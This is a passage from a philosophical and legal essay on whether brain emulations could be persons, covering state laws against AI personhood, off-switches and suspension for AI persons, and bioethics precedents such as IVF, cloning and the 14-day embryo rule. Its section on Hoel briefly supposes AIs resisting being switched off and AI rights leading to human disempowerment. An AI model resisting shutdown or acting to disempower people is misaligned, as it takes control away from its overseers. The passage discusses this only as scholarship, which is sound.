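Emulations are a harder case for a purely genetic rule than companies are. Some people defend the personhood of embryos by pointing to the thinking, feeling adults they may become. An emulation of a forty-year-old would already be such an adult. Yet under the genetic rule, an embryo of a few cells has a claim to personhood that the emulation lacks, even if the emulation can describe her childhood and the embryo has no brain. Defenders of the rule can accept this, and some would, but they can't then say that they protect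 embryos because of the adults those embryos might become.

Kalantry prefers law professor Jessica Berg's theory that a natural person must be biologically human and born alive. Anything else can be a juridical person if it has morally relevant interests, such as an interest in not suffering, or if recognising it would benefit natural persons and society. Kalantry thinks that today's AI meets neither condition but that a future AI might meet one or both.

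A sentient emulation would have such interests, so it could qualify as a person under Berg's theory. But it would be a juridical person, and the rights of juridical persons must give way when they infringe those of natural persons. If an emulation needed electricity to keep running and humans wanted that electricity for something trivial, the theory would need another rule to protect the emulation. Berg's best example of a juridical person is a company, which isn't sentient and so doesn't suffer when it closes.

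### No way to reopen the question

Rost objects to the form of the state laws. He notes that none has a sunset clause, requires a scientific review, or separates today's AI from whatever comes later. A law declaring AI non-conscious would have the same wording whether it was right or wrong, and these laws include no way to correct an error. Rost agrees that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but he cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI will have some inner experience within a decade.

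These laws are ordinary statutes, which a legislature can repeal at any time and a court may strike down, so he goes too far in saying that they close the question permanently. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which sues on behalf of animals, has challenged Utah's law as a breach of the separation of powers, and Rost describes the case as pending.

He argues more convincingly that institutions can treat a matter as closed even when the law allows them to pursue it. In 1996 Congress forbade the Centers for Disease Control to spend money promoting gun control. Research on gun violence remained legal, but funding for it fell by 96% and stayed low for 24 years. He admits the comparison is imperfect, because Congress controlled that agency's money and the state AI laws don't restrict research funding. But a laboratory deciding whether to give an emulated animal painkillers could still use the state's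 declaration that the animal is nonsentient as a reason not to.

Rost suggests that Oklahoma's bill could have set the law to expire after ten years unless legislators renewed it. Ten years may be too short for emulations. Ray Kurzweil, one of the most optimistic forecasters, called the end of the 2030s a "conservative projection" for uploading, in a passage Hubbard quotes. A law passed in 2026 would come up for renewal in 2036, quite possibly before any human had been emulated, and legislators would renew it for the same reasons they passed it.

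His other suggestion fits emulations better. It would require a legislature to review the ban if a body such as the National Academies found that the science of AI cognition had materially changed. For emulations, a legislature could choose a more definite trigger, such as a working emulation of a nonhuman mammal that meets a published standard of accuracy. It would then reconsider the ban before any human emulation could be harmed by delay or bring legal claims.

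### Personhood with an off-switch

Two arguments from late 2026 concern what would happen to humans if some machines became persons. In "The Rights Monster", the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Aguirre argue against machines becoming persons. Hoel (2026) cites that paper in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* for the claim that giving AIs the rights of natural persons would rapidly lead to human disempowerment.

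Hoel would avoid the problem by building AI that no serious theory of consciousness could apply to. Hoel's model for this is a giant lookup table, which matches each input to a stored answer and does nothing else. Hoel argues that if everyone knew AIs felt nothing, nobody would have a reason to give them rights, and the AIs would have no selfish moral reason to resist being switched off.

This approach doesn't help with emulations, whatever its merits for chatbots. A faithful emulation must keep the original brain's loops, memory and learning, which matter in theories of consciousness. Hoel also reasons that an alien brain made of neurons and much like ours would have a similar potential for consciousness. An emulation has no neurons, but it would otherwise resemble our brains more than any other software would. Hoel regards consciousness as central to moral value, so a conscious emulation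 would have the kind of claim that the design is meant to prevent. The danger to humans would still be a reason to refuse that claim, but refusing it would wrong the emulation.

In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) ask whether a state could still switch off a dangerous AI that was legally a natural person. They argue that rights and safety conflict less than critics fear. They think today's systems don't qualify for personhood, and they don't recommend building ones that would.

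Governments can dissolve companies, so they could also end an AI whose legal personhood was modeled on a company's. An upload with this thin form of personhood would face the same risk. She could own her house, but her legal status would not protect her life.

A natural person, by contrast, would plausibly have a fundamental right to go on existing. Alexander and Simon argue that deleting an AI person would raise serious problems under that right, but suspending it need not. The operator would stop the system, store everything needed to resume it, and periodically review whether resuming it was safe. They compare suspension to the ways U.S. law already lets the state confine people who may be dangerous, through quarantine, involuntary commitment and pretrial detention, rather than to execution. They need to show only that a pause on the same machine isn't death, not that someone survives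 being moved to another machine. Computers run in separate clock ticks, so an AI already pauses constantly, and switching it off makes one of those pauses longer.

This reasoning applies easily to a running emulation, with two reservations. First, a detained human can telephone her lawyer, read the evidence against her and attend the hearing. A suspended emulation can do none of these, so a fair procedure would have to wake her for the review, perhaps without network access. Second, quarantine ends when the infection does, but an emulation might be dangerous because of abilities she will always have, so repeated reviews could extend her suspension beyond the lifetimes of everyone she knew.

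It is also unclear why an emulation should need a compulsory off-switch. An emulated librarian would be about as dangerous as a biological one, unless speed, copying or access to computer systems made her more so, and a state could limit those without requiring a switch. A rule requiring switches for everyone who thinks with artificial parts would also cover the man in Case 6. His devices control his breathing, so switching them off would kill his body unless a hospital had a ventilator ready.

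An off-switch also doesn't fully address Hoel's fear. Courts could use it against an individual who threatened people, but they could not justly use it against ten million peaceful emulations who had paid their taxes, completed the waiting period and outvoted everyone else.

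## Deciding before or after the first case: emulation ethics and bioethics

Several American states have passed laws that would probably deny an emulation legal personhood, although nobody has made one. There are precedents for acting this early in bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology. Bioethicists have written about techniques long before they worked, and in one important case lawmakers set a limit that no laboratory could yet reach. But two famous cases fit fairly well with a common account of the field, in which scientists do something startling, the public becomes alarmed, and a committee then works out what to think.

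### IVF and cloning

Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, was born in July 1978. Four years later the British government set up a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) led to an Act of Parliament in 1990, and the official notes to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* trace the 1990 Act back to the report and Brown's birth. The committee believed it could "react only to what we knew, and what we could realistically foresee". It also saw real dangers in legislating too fast without public consensus.

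Politicians reacted much faster to cloning. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced Dolly, a sheep they made by putting the nucleus of an adult sheep's cell into an egg. On 24 February Clinton asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission to report on the legal and ethical issues within ninety days (*Letter to National Bioethics Advisory Commission Chair Harold Shapiro*, 1997). The commission recounts that he also stopped federal funding for attempts to clone people. It published its recommendations in June. On 9 June Clinton sent Congress a bill against human cloning (*Message to the Congress Transmitting Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation*), but Congress never passed it.

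For brain death and surrogacy, too, practice largely came before rules. Hospitals had used ventilators for years before a Harvard committee proposed a new criterion of death in 1968, and Britain banned commercial surrogacy agencies only after a paid surrogate gave birth in January 1985.

The commission reported after Dolly the sheep was cloned, but still before anyone had cloned a human. The equivalent for emulations would be a working emulation of a mouse, and a legislature that waited for one could still act before the first human emulation.

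### Arguments that came before the technique

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg discussed cloning people in *Experimental Genetics and Human Evolution* in 1966, when biologists had cloned frogs but no mammals. He also asked what status part-human hybrids would have. He expected that in practice the law would favour whatever looked human enough to trouble people's consciences and didn't cost too much to raise. He thought the potential to communicate within the species would be a more rational test. His prediction implies that the law would be unlikely to favour an emulation with no face, running on expensive hardware, even though it would do well on his test.

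The theologian Paul Ramsey attacked cloning in *Fabricated Man* (1970). He and Leon Kass, a physician who had turned to ethics, then attacked IVF in medical journals in 1971 and 1972. By then, researchers had fertilised human eggs in a dish but had not produced a baby. Ramsey and Kass argued that doctors could find out whether IVF harmed children only by making some children that way, and that those children could not consent to the experiment.

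Millions of healthy births have since removed most of the worry about IVF's safety, but they don't refute Ramsey's objection that nobody was entitled to take the risk in the first place. That objection would apply more strongly to a human emulation. Doctors had some evidence that IVF could produce a healthy mammal, because rabbits conceived that way had been born in 1959, whereas the first emulated humans may well be damaged.

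These writers show that bioethical debate began before Louise Brown was born. But they were arguing about whether to use a technique, and no government turned their conclusions into a rule.

### A limit nobody could reach

Lawmakers adopted one rule well before scientists could break it. In 1979 an American advisory board proposed that laboratories keep human embryos alive for no more than fourteen days after fertilisation. The Warnock Committee recommended the same limit, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it law in Britain. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), nobody at the time could grow embryos beyond five or six days. Greely's *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* (2022) puts the technical limit at about seven days and calls the rule "a truly academic issue" for most of its history.

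The fourteen-day limit became a practical constraint in 2016, when one British and one American team reported growing embryos for up to fourteen days. Both ended their experiments because of the limit, according to *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*. The rule had been written decades earlier, when nobody could perform such an experiment, and it took effect at the point it was meant to.

The committee managed this by declining to say when an embryo becomes a person. It thought the answer would mix facts with moral judgements, so it asked instead how it is right to treat an embryo. This question had no obvious numerical answer, because development is continuous and the committee found no single stage that mattered more than the others. But it thought the public needed a precise limit.

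Witnesses suggested several time limits. Someone who cared only about pain could allow research until the neural tube begins to close, at twenty-two or twenty-three days, and subtract a few days to be safe. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists proposed seventeen days, when early neural development begins, and the British Medical Association proposed fourteen. The committee chose fourteen because the primitive streak, a heap of cells that marks the start of an individual embryo, forms at about day fifteen. Three of the sixteen members still rejected all research on embryos, and four others rejected making embryos for research.

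Warnock later admitted that the 14-day limit might have been slightly different. She wanted a law that people could apply, and BioEdge (2026) quotes her as saying that "everyone can count up to 14". Chan (2018), in *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*, describes the limit as a policy compromise between people with irreconcilable views, rather than a finding about what embryos are.

The limit was also easy to accept in 1984 because it didn't restrict researchers then, as it does now. The British regulator recommended a 28-day limit in 2024, according to BioNews' *NCOB director calls for modernisation of embryo and fertility research regulations*, and in December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics found a strong case for 30 days. Under the Council's proposal, researchers would have to justify a particular limit for each project that went beyond day 14. Opponents can call this the slippery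 slope they predicted. Chan replies that some rules ought to change, and compares this change to giving women the vote.

There is no equally convenient measure for emulations. Counting days works for embryos because they all develop on roughly the same timetable, but an emulated adult would wake fully developed. A fourteen-day limit would also allow an emulation running at a thousand times human speed to live for 38 years. Embryology already faces a similar difficulty. Scientists can now coax stem cells into structures that resemble embryos, and since no sperm fertilised an egg, there is no day zero to count from. Chan adds that one may have to let such a structure develop past the limit to learn whether it could ever have become a human being. Similarly, someone may have to run a scan to learn whether it contains a working mind.

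The twinning argument also fails for emulations. Day fifteen matters partly because an embryo can no longer split into identical twins once the primitive streak has formed, so from then on there is one definite individual. But an operator can copy an emulation at any age, so no emulation would ever count as an individual if individuality required being unable to split.

The committee's rules on frozen embryos apply better to stored scans. Doctors had achieved only a few pregnancies from frozen embryos when the committee reported. It recommended that nobody should own an embryo, that the couple should control its use, and that after ten years control should pass to the organisation storing it. A legislature could regulate scans the same way, again without deciding whether a scan is a person. The woman who was scanned would control the file but couldn't sell it. The ten-year limit would be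 harsh in Case 1, though, because the scan may be her only chance of waking up.

The committee also recommended that a child whose embryo was still frozen when its father died be disregarded for purposes of inheritance, so that executors could finish their work. An emulation started years after the original's death would create the same problem for executors, and a court could close the estate for the same reason without ruling on who the emulation was.

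### Artificial wombs divide birth in two

In 2017 a team in Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive for four weeks in a sealed bag of artificial amniotic fluid. The lambs were about as developed as human babies at 24 weeks, near the limit of survival, and came out healthy. Before anyone had tried the device on a human, Romanis (2018), in *Artificial womb technology and the frontiers of human reproduction*, proposed the word "gestateling" for a human inside one. She argued that a gestateling would be neither a fetus nor a baby, because it would have left its mother's body but would still be gestating.

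The philosopher Nick Colgrove objected that anything recently removed from its mother is a newborn by definition. Romanis (2019), in *Artificial womb technology and the significance of birth*, answers that birth consists of two events: the child leaves the mother's body, and its own body changes so that it can live outside, for example by clearing fluid from its lungs. These had always happened together, so nobody needed to ask which one was birth. In an artificial womb only the first happens, so the gestateling is "born only in a geographical sense".

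Location is a crude test of birth, but a physiological test needs details too. *Location, location, location*, which reports interviews with health professionals, cites Kingma and Finn's view that the gestateling is not physiologically born because it doesn't breathe and keeps its umbilical cord. *Death and the artificial placenta* notes that if a gestateling is a newborn, existing law covers its death as an ordinary neonatal death, but if it is something else, the law has a gap.

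Bioethics sometimes divides its concepts before a case arrives, as it did with artificial wombs. *Exogestation for treating premature births and congenital diseases* reported in January 2024 that human trials were approaching, and quoted Romanis as saying that no human being had ever gestated outside the body. The two meanings of "born" call for the same kind of work in the case of emulations.

Romanis also doubts that settling the gestateling's moral status would help much. Colgrove gives it the same status as a newborn but says this doesn't imply a right to life. Doctors would still have to decide whom to enrol in the first trial and when they may switch the machine off. A debate about status alone also leaves out the pregnant woman, whose body and choices are involved. Debates about emulations can similarly leave out the original person, for instance when somebody proposes running a thousand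 copies of her and asks only what the copies are owed.

Lab-grown brain organoids have prompted similar work. Kataoka, Lee and Sawai (2024), in *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications*, report that present law treats organoids as property and that no organoid, however mature, can be a natural person, because no mother delivered it. They suspect this is a fault in the law. In many countries, a human individual dies when the brain permanently loses its ability to integrate the body. This criterion was written for patients on ventilators, but it may also commit lawmakers to a position on organoids, perhaps that one able to integrate a body would be a human individual.

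### What remains of the contrast

Bioethicists plainly did more than react. Two differences from the work on emulations survive, and neither is about dates alone.

Bioethicists had more evidence to work with than writers on emulation have now. Rabbits had been born through IVF before Louise Brown was, Dolly the sheep had been cloned before a commission considered human cloning, and lambs had been kept alive in artificial wombs before bioethicists coined "gestateling" for a human developing in one. Even the fourteen-day limit on embryo research applied to embryos that scientists could already make and watch for several days. Nobody has emulated a mouse, and the simulations of flies are incomplete.

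The other difference is that the early bioethics rules did not have to settle who counts as a person. Warnock's limit set the point at which laboratories had to stop, and the American commission wanted to stop people from making cloned children. Neither had to decide whether the resulting child would be a person, because people already agreed that a baby is one, however it was conceived. With emulations, disagreement about personhood would continue even after the technology worked. Proposals such as a capacity test or a ban on AI personhood therefore try to settle in advance a question that the Warnock Committee deliberately left alone.

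### Why decide early

Existing law protected the first IVF baby from birth. Doctors had to feed and treat her, and hurting her was a crime, even though Parliament did not pass a law about IVF for another twelve years. The first human emulation would have no such protection unless someone wrote it into law beforehand. Without such a law, an operator could delete or edit the emulation on its first day without breaking any law made for its benefit.

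Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* argues that we can't hope to resolve the ethics of brain emulation "after the fact". It lists rights that its writer first proposed in 2010, including a right not to be shut down against one's will, a right to see one's own source code, and a right to copy oneself. The right to copy oneself shows how early rules can go wrong, because if it were unlimited, no one could stop a person from winning an election with the votes of their copies.

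Delay is more harmful when minds can be copied and run quickly. Cloned children would take nine months to be born and years to grow up, so a slow legislature could catch up. An operator could start thousands of emulations in a day. If they ran at a thousand times human speed, the ninety days that Clinton gave his commission would be about 246 years for each of them, and the twelve years between Louise Brown's birth and the 1990 Act would be 12,000 years.

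Waiting for the first case would also allow financial interests in the answer to become entrenched. David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. A company that had borrowed money against ten thousand emulated clerks would have strong reasons to deny that they were persons, and so would its bank. Parliament set aside £20 million to compensate slaveholders when it abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, but nothing for the people they had enslaved.

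The Collingridge dilemma only partly supports making rules early. Correcting course is harder later, but the lack of knowledge at the start is an equally real problem. Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes people can detect and readily correct.

### Whether our concepts reach that far

Some philosophers think the early knowledge is missing for a deeper reason. W. V. Quine, reviewing a book on identity in 1972, doubted that we could work out what being the same person requires in unprecedented circumstances. To expect an answer, he wrote, is to suppose that words have a logical force "beyond what our past needs have invested them with". People developed the phrase "same person" for beings who never split. On Quine's view, its meaning may not determine whether the emulation in Case 2 is the woman who lay down on the table.

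In *Real People* (1988), Kathleen Wilkes made a related complaint about a story in which people divide like amoebae. She objected that it leaves out almost everything one would need to know, such as how often people divide, whether they can predict or prevent it, whether they marry, and what happens to the marriage if they do. She argued that a world in which people regularly split would differ so much from ours that we can learn little from our reactions to the story. She preferred to study unusual real cases, such as patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons had separated.

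Defenders of thought experiments can fill in more of the background, as some writers on emulations do. Shulman and Bostrom, for example, specify how voting and benefits would work among copies. This only partly answers Wilkes, because the more fully writers describe a society of copies, the less it resembles the situations in which we learned to judge.

Both objections are stronger against verdicts about identity and number than against judgements about pain. If an emulation feels what a woman feels when a surgeon cuts her without an anaesthetic, that experience is bad for it, and we can see this without a rule for the phrase "same person". But we don't have evidence that an emulation feels anything. A careful legislator could therefore forbid cruelty to emulations early and decide later how marriage law applies to copies.

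### Intuitions formed among ordinary humans

Schwitzgebel and Garza extend the doubt from concepts to moral judgement. They point out that common-sense physics works for throwing stones and loading baskets but goes badly wrong for things that are very small or very fast. Common-sense ethics developed among humans, who varied within fairly narrow limits. It may be just as unreliable about minds that split and merge at will, or about cheerful servants designed to want to die.

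Physicists could correct our intuitions because they had theories they could test. Ethics may have no such theories to replace intuitions with. Philosophers test a moral theory largely by asking whether its results seem acceptable, and most reject a theory that would have us give everything to Nozick's utility monster. If our reactions to such creatures are worthless as evidence, they can't count against the theory.

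Schwitzgebel and Garza believe that there are moral facts and that people might get them badly wrong here. As a partial way out, they suggest that an action may be right if humans who thought about it carefully enough would tend to regard it as right, somewhat as a thing is brown if it looks brown to normal people in normal light. Moral facts could then never be very far from our best judgement. Different societies might give different rights to minds that split, and each might reach a stable and coherent view. But they hold that any society would be a moral disaster if it made large numbers of minds as self-aware and as capable of suffering as ours, only to torture or enslave them for trivial reasons.

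Waiting may not improve anyone's judgement, though this warning is usually a reason to wait. People judging now lack experience with emulations. But people who grow up with emulated servants will have firm intuitions about them, as people who grew up with slaves did, and those intuitions may be the product of a practice that benefits them.

The warning also applies to some cases more than others. An unaltered emulation of a human would be the least strange artificial mind, since its fears and attachments would be human. Our intuitions fail mostly because of what an operator can do to a mind, such as running a thousand copies of it or blending it with others. In Case 1 there is only one instance of the woman, and in Case 6 the man still comes home for dinner. It would be reasonable to trust our judgement about cases like these sooner than about the thousand copies.

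### Turning "if" into "now"

In *If and Then* (2007), a paper mainly about nanotechnology, the philosopher of technology Alfred Nordmann objects to working out the ethics of imagined technologies in advance. He describes a common kind of argument that begins with something that might happen and ends by treating it as a problem that demands attention now. For example, if surgeons could upload a mind, we would have to decide who owns the upload's house, but it doesn't follow that we must decide now. Nordmann adds that ethical concern is limited, so people who devote it to imagined futures have less for the present.

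Organoid research faces the same problem. Jackson (2024), in *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research*, reports that some American neuroscientists called for a complete moratorium in 2019 until researchers could screen organoids for consciousness, while others consider the issue highly speculative. She notes that stopping the research could harm patients with serious brain diseases. Kataoka and colleagues respond to exaggerated fears by giving each legal issue a rough date. For instance, they treat donors' consent as urgent and place advanced cognition in an organoid in the distant future.

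Rebecca Roache answered the charge in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008). She argues that limiting ethicists to what exists or is very likely would leave science without ethical guidance and rule out some of our most important debates. In her view, the amount of speculation is a distraction, and ethicists should concentrate on whatever does most to promote what is valuable, which can include an unlikely event if enough depends on it.

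Roache seems right that a question can be worth studying even if the situation it concerns is unlikely. People insure their houses against fires they don't expect. But unlike insurance, which pays out after a fire, an essay on emulated voters helps only if somebody remembers it when such voters exist. General work, such as separating questions of status from questions of identity, therefore has an advantage over detailed schemes for institutions that may not exist by then.

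Nordmann's point applies more strongly to statutes than to philosophers' essays, because a statute binds people once it takes effect. If a statute about imagined machines defines its terms loosely, it may apply to people who already exist, such as a patient with a brain implant.

### A decision rather than a discovery

The philosopher Hilary Putnam thought that waiting for more facts was a mistake. In *Robots: Machines or Artificially Created Life?* (1964), he imagined robots whose psychological states were related to one another and to behaviour exactly as ours are. He found that none of the arguments he examined for or against calling them conscious settled the matter, and concluded that the question "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". He favoured counting such robots as conscious. Discriminating between beings because their parts are hard or soft seemed to him as silly as discriminating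 by skin colour, a comparison that Bostrom and Yudkowsky also made later.

Putnam expected philosophical prejudices to turn into political ones once robots existed and demanded their rights. In 1964 nobody owned such a robot or feared losing a job to one, so people could still discuss the problem disinterestedly. That advantage has partly gone, because companies now sell machines that talk and legislators have begun to vote on how to classify them.

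Putnam is clearly right about legal personhood, since a legislature can grant it, as it does to companies. His view is much harder to accept for experience, because a community's decision about whether to call emulations conscious doesn't change whether they feel pain. Someone who believes there is a fact about whether they do will regard the decision as a consequential guess.

Philosophers of technology have recently studied how inventions put this sort of pressure on concepts, and they call it conceptual disruption. Jeroen Hopster and Guido Löhr distinguish three forms in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology* (2023).

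- In a conceptual *gap*, no existing concept fits. Romanis coined "gestateling" to fill one, and we have no good word for the condition of somebody whose emulation is paused, who is neither dead nor exactly alive.
- In an *overlap*, several concepts fit and pull in different directions. An upload is a computer program and, on some views, also a widow.
- In a *misalignment*, a concept applies clearly enough but no longer serves our values. Legal age is an example, since it could make a surgeon's new emulation a minor.

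Hopster and Löhr argue that people who respond to such disruption are usually trying to preserve a concept's function rather than improve the concept. For example, after the ventilator came into use, doctors and lawyers revised the criterion of death so that families could still use a declaration of death to know when to mourn, and surgeons to know when to stop.

This turns Putnam's decision into something one can argue about, because a proposed meaning can serve its purpose well or badly. But we use "person" for several purposes: to decide who may not be killed, who can be punished, and how many votes to count. For humans, one concept served them all. For a thousand copies that can each suffer but may have to share one vote, a single yes or no would serve at least one of these purposes badly. It may be better to decide about protection, responsibility and voting separately.

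### Provisional rules and final ones

The American cloning commission made a provisional decision. In *Recommendations of the Commission*, it proposed that Congress ban attempts to create a child by cloning, because the method was unsafe. It insisted on a sunset clause, so that the ban would lapse after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. Before then, an official body would have to report on the science and the ethical debate. The ban was also to be worded so that it did not affect the cloning of cells and animals. A draft of the bill among the papers of the Domestic Policy Council set the deadline for the report at four and a half years and required a recommendation on whether the ban should continue.

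| Rule or proposal | What it settles | State of the technology at the time | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| British 14-day limit | How long a laboratory may grow an embryo | Embryos survived for about a week | Parliament amends the Act |
| American cloning ban, proposed in 1997 | Whether anyone may create a child by cloning | One cloned sheep | It lapses unless Congress renews it |
| "Gestateling", 2018 | What to call a human in an artificial womb | Healthy lambs, no humans | Writers stop using the word |
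| State laws against AI personhood | What can be a legal person | No emulated mammal | The legislature repeals the law |

Even a rule without an expiry date can last if its basis is sound. One of the people who later reviewed the 1990 Act wrote for the Progress Educational Trust that the regulator had struggled to keep up with technology, but that the Act's foundations still held: the embryo had some protection but not human rights.

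Setting rules early does not ensure that people follow them. Chan wrote in July 2018 that somebody might soon announce the first baby with an edited genome. That November, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins with edited genomes, after decades of debate and despite widespread agreement among scientists that it was too soon. A court sent him to prison, but that did not undo the edits. An operator who secretly started an emulation would be even harder to catch, because there would be no pregnancy to notice.

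The commission wrote that "Time is an ally", since a delay would bring more data from animals and a fuller public debate. That was true of a ban on *making* clones, because no cloned child existed who could be harmed by the delay, and it would be equally true of a temporary ban on making human emulations. It isn't true of a temporary refusal to protect emulations that are already running, because they might be doing unpaid work or be in pain during five years of further study.

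Anyone drafting a sunset clause therefore needs to consider what happens if the legislature does nothing. If a law denying status to emulations expires, courts and lawmakers can reconsider the question, but if a law against deleting or hurting emulations expires, operators are free to do both. Exclusions should therefore lapse unless the legislature renews them, while protections should stay in force until it replaces them. Votes and inheritances are harder to handle this way, because taking them back after a trial period would be very difficult and perhaps wrong.
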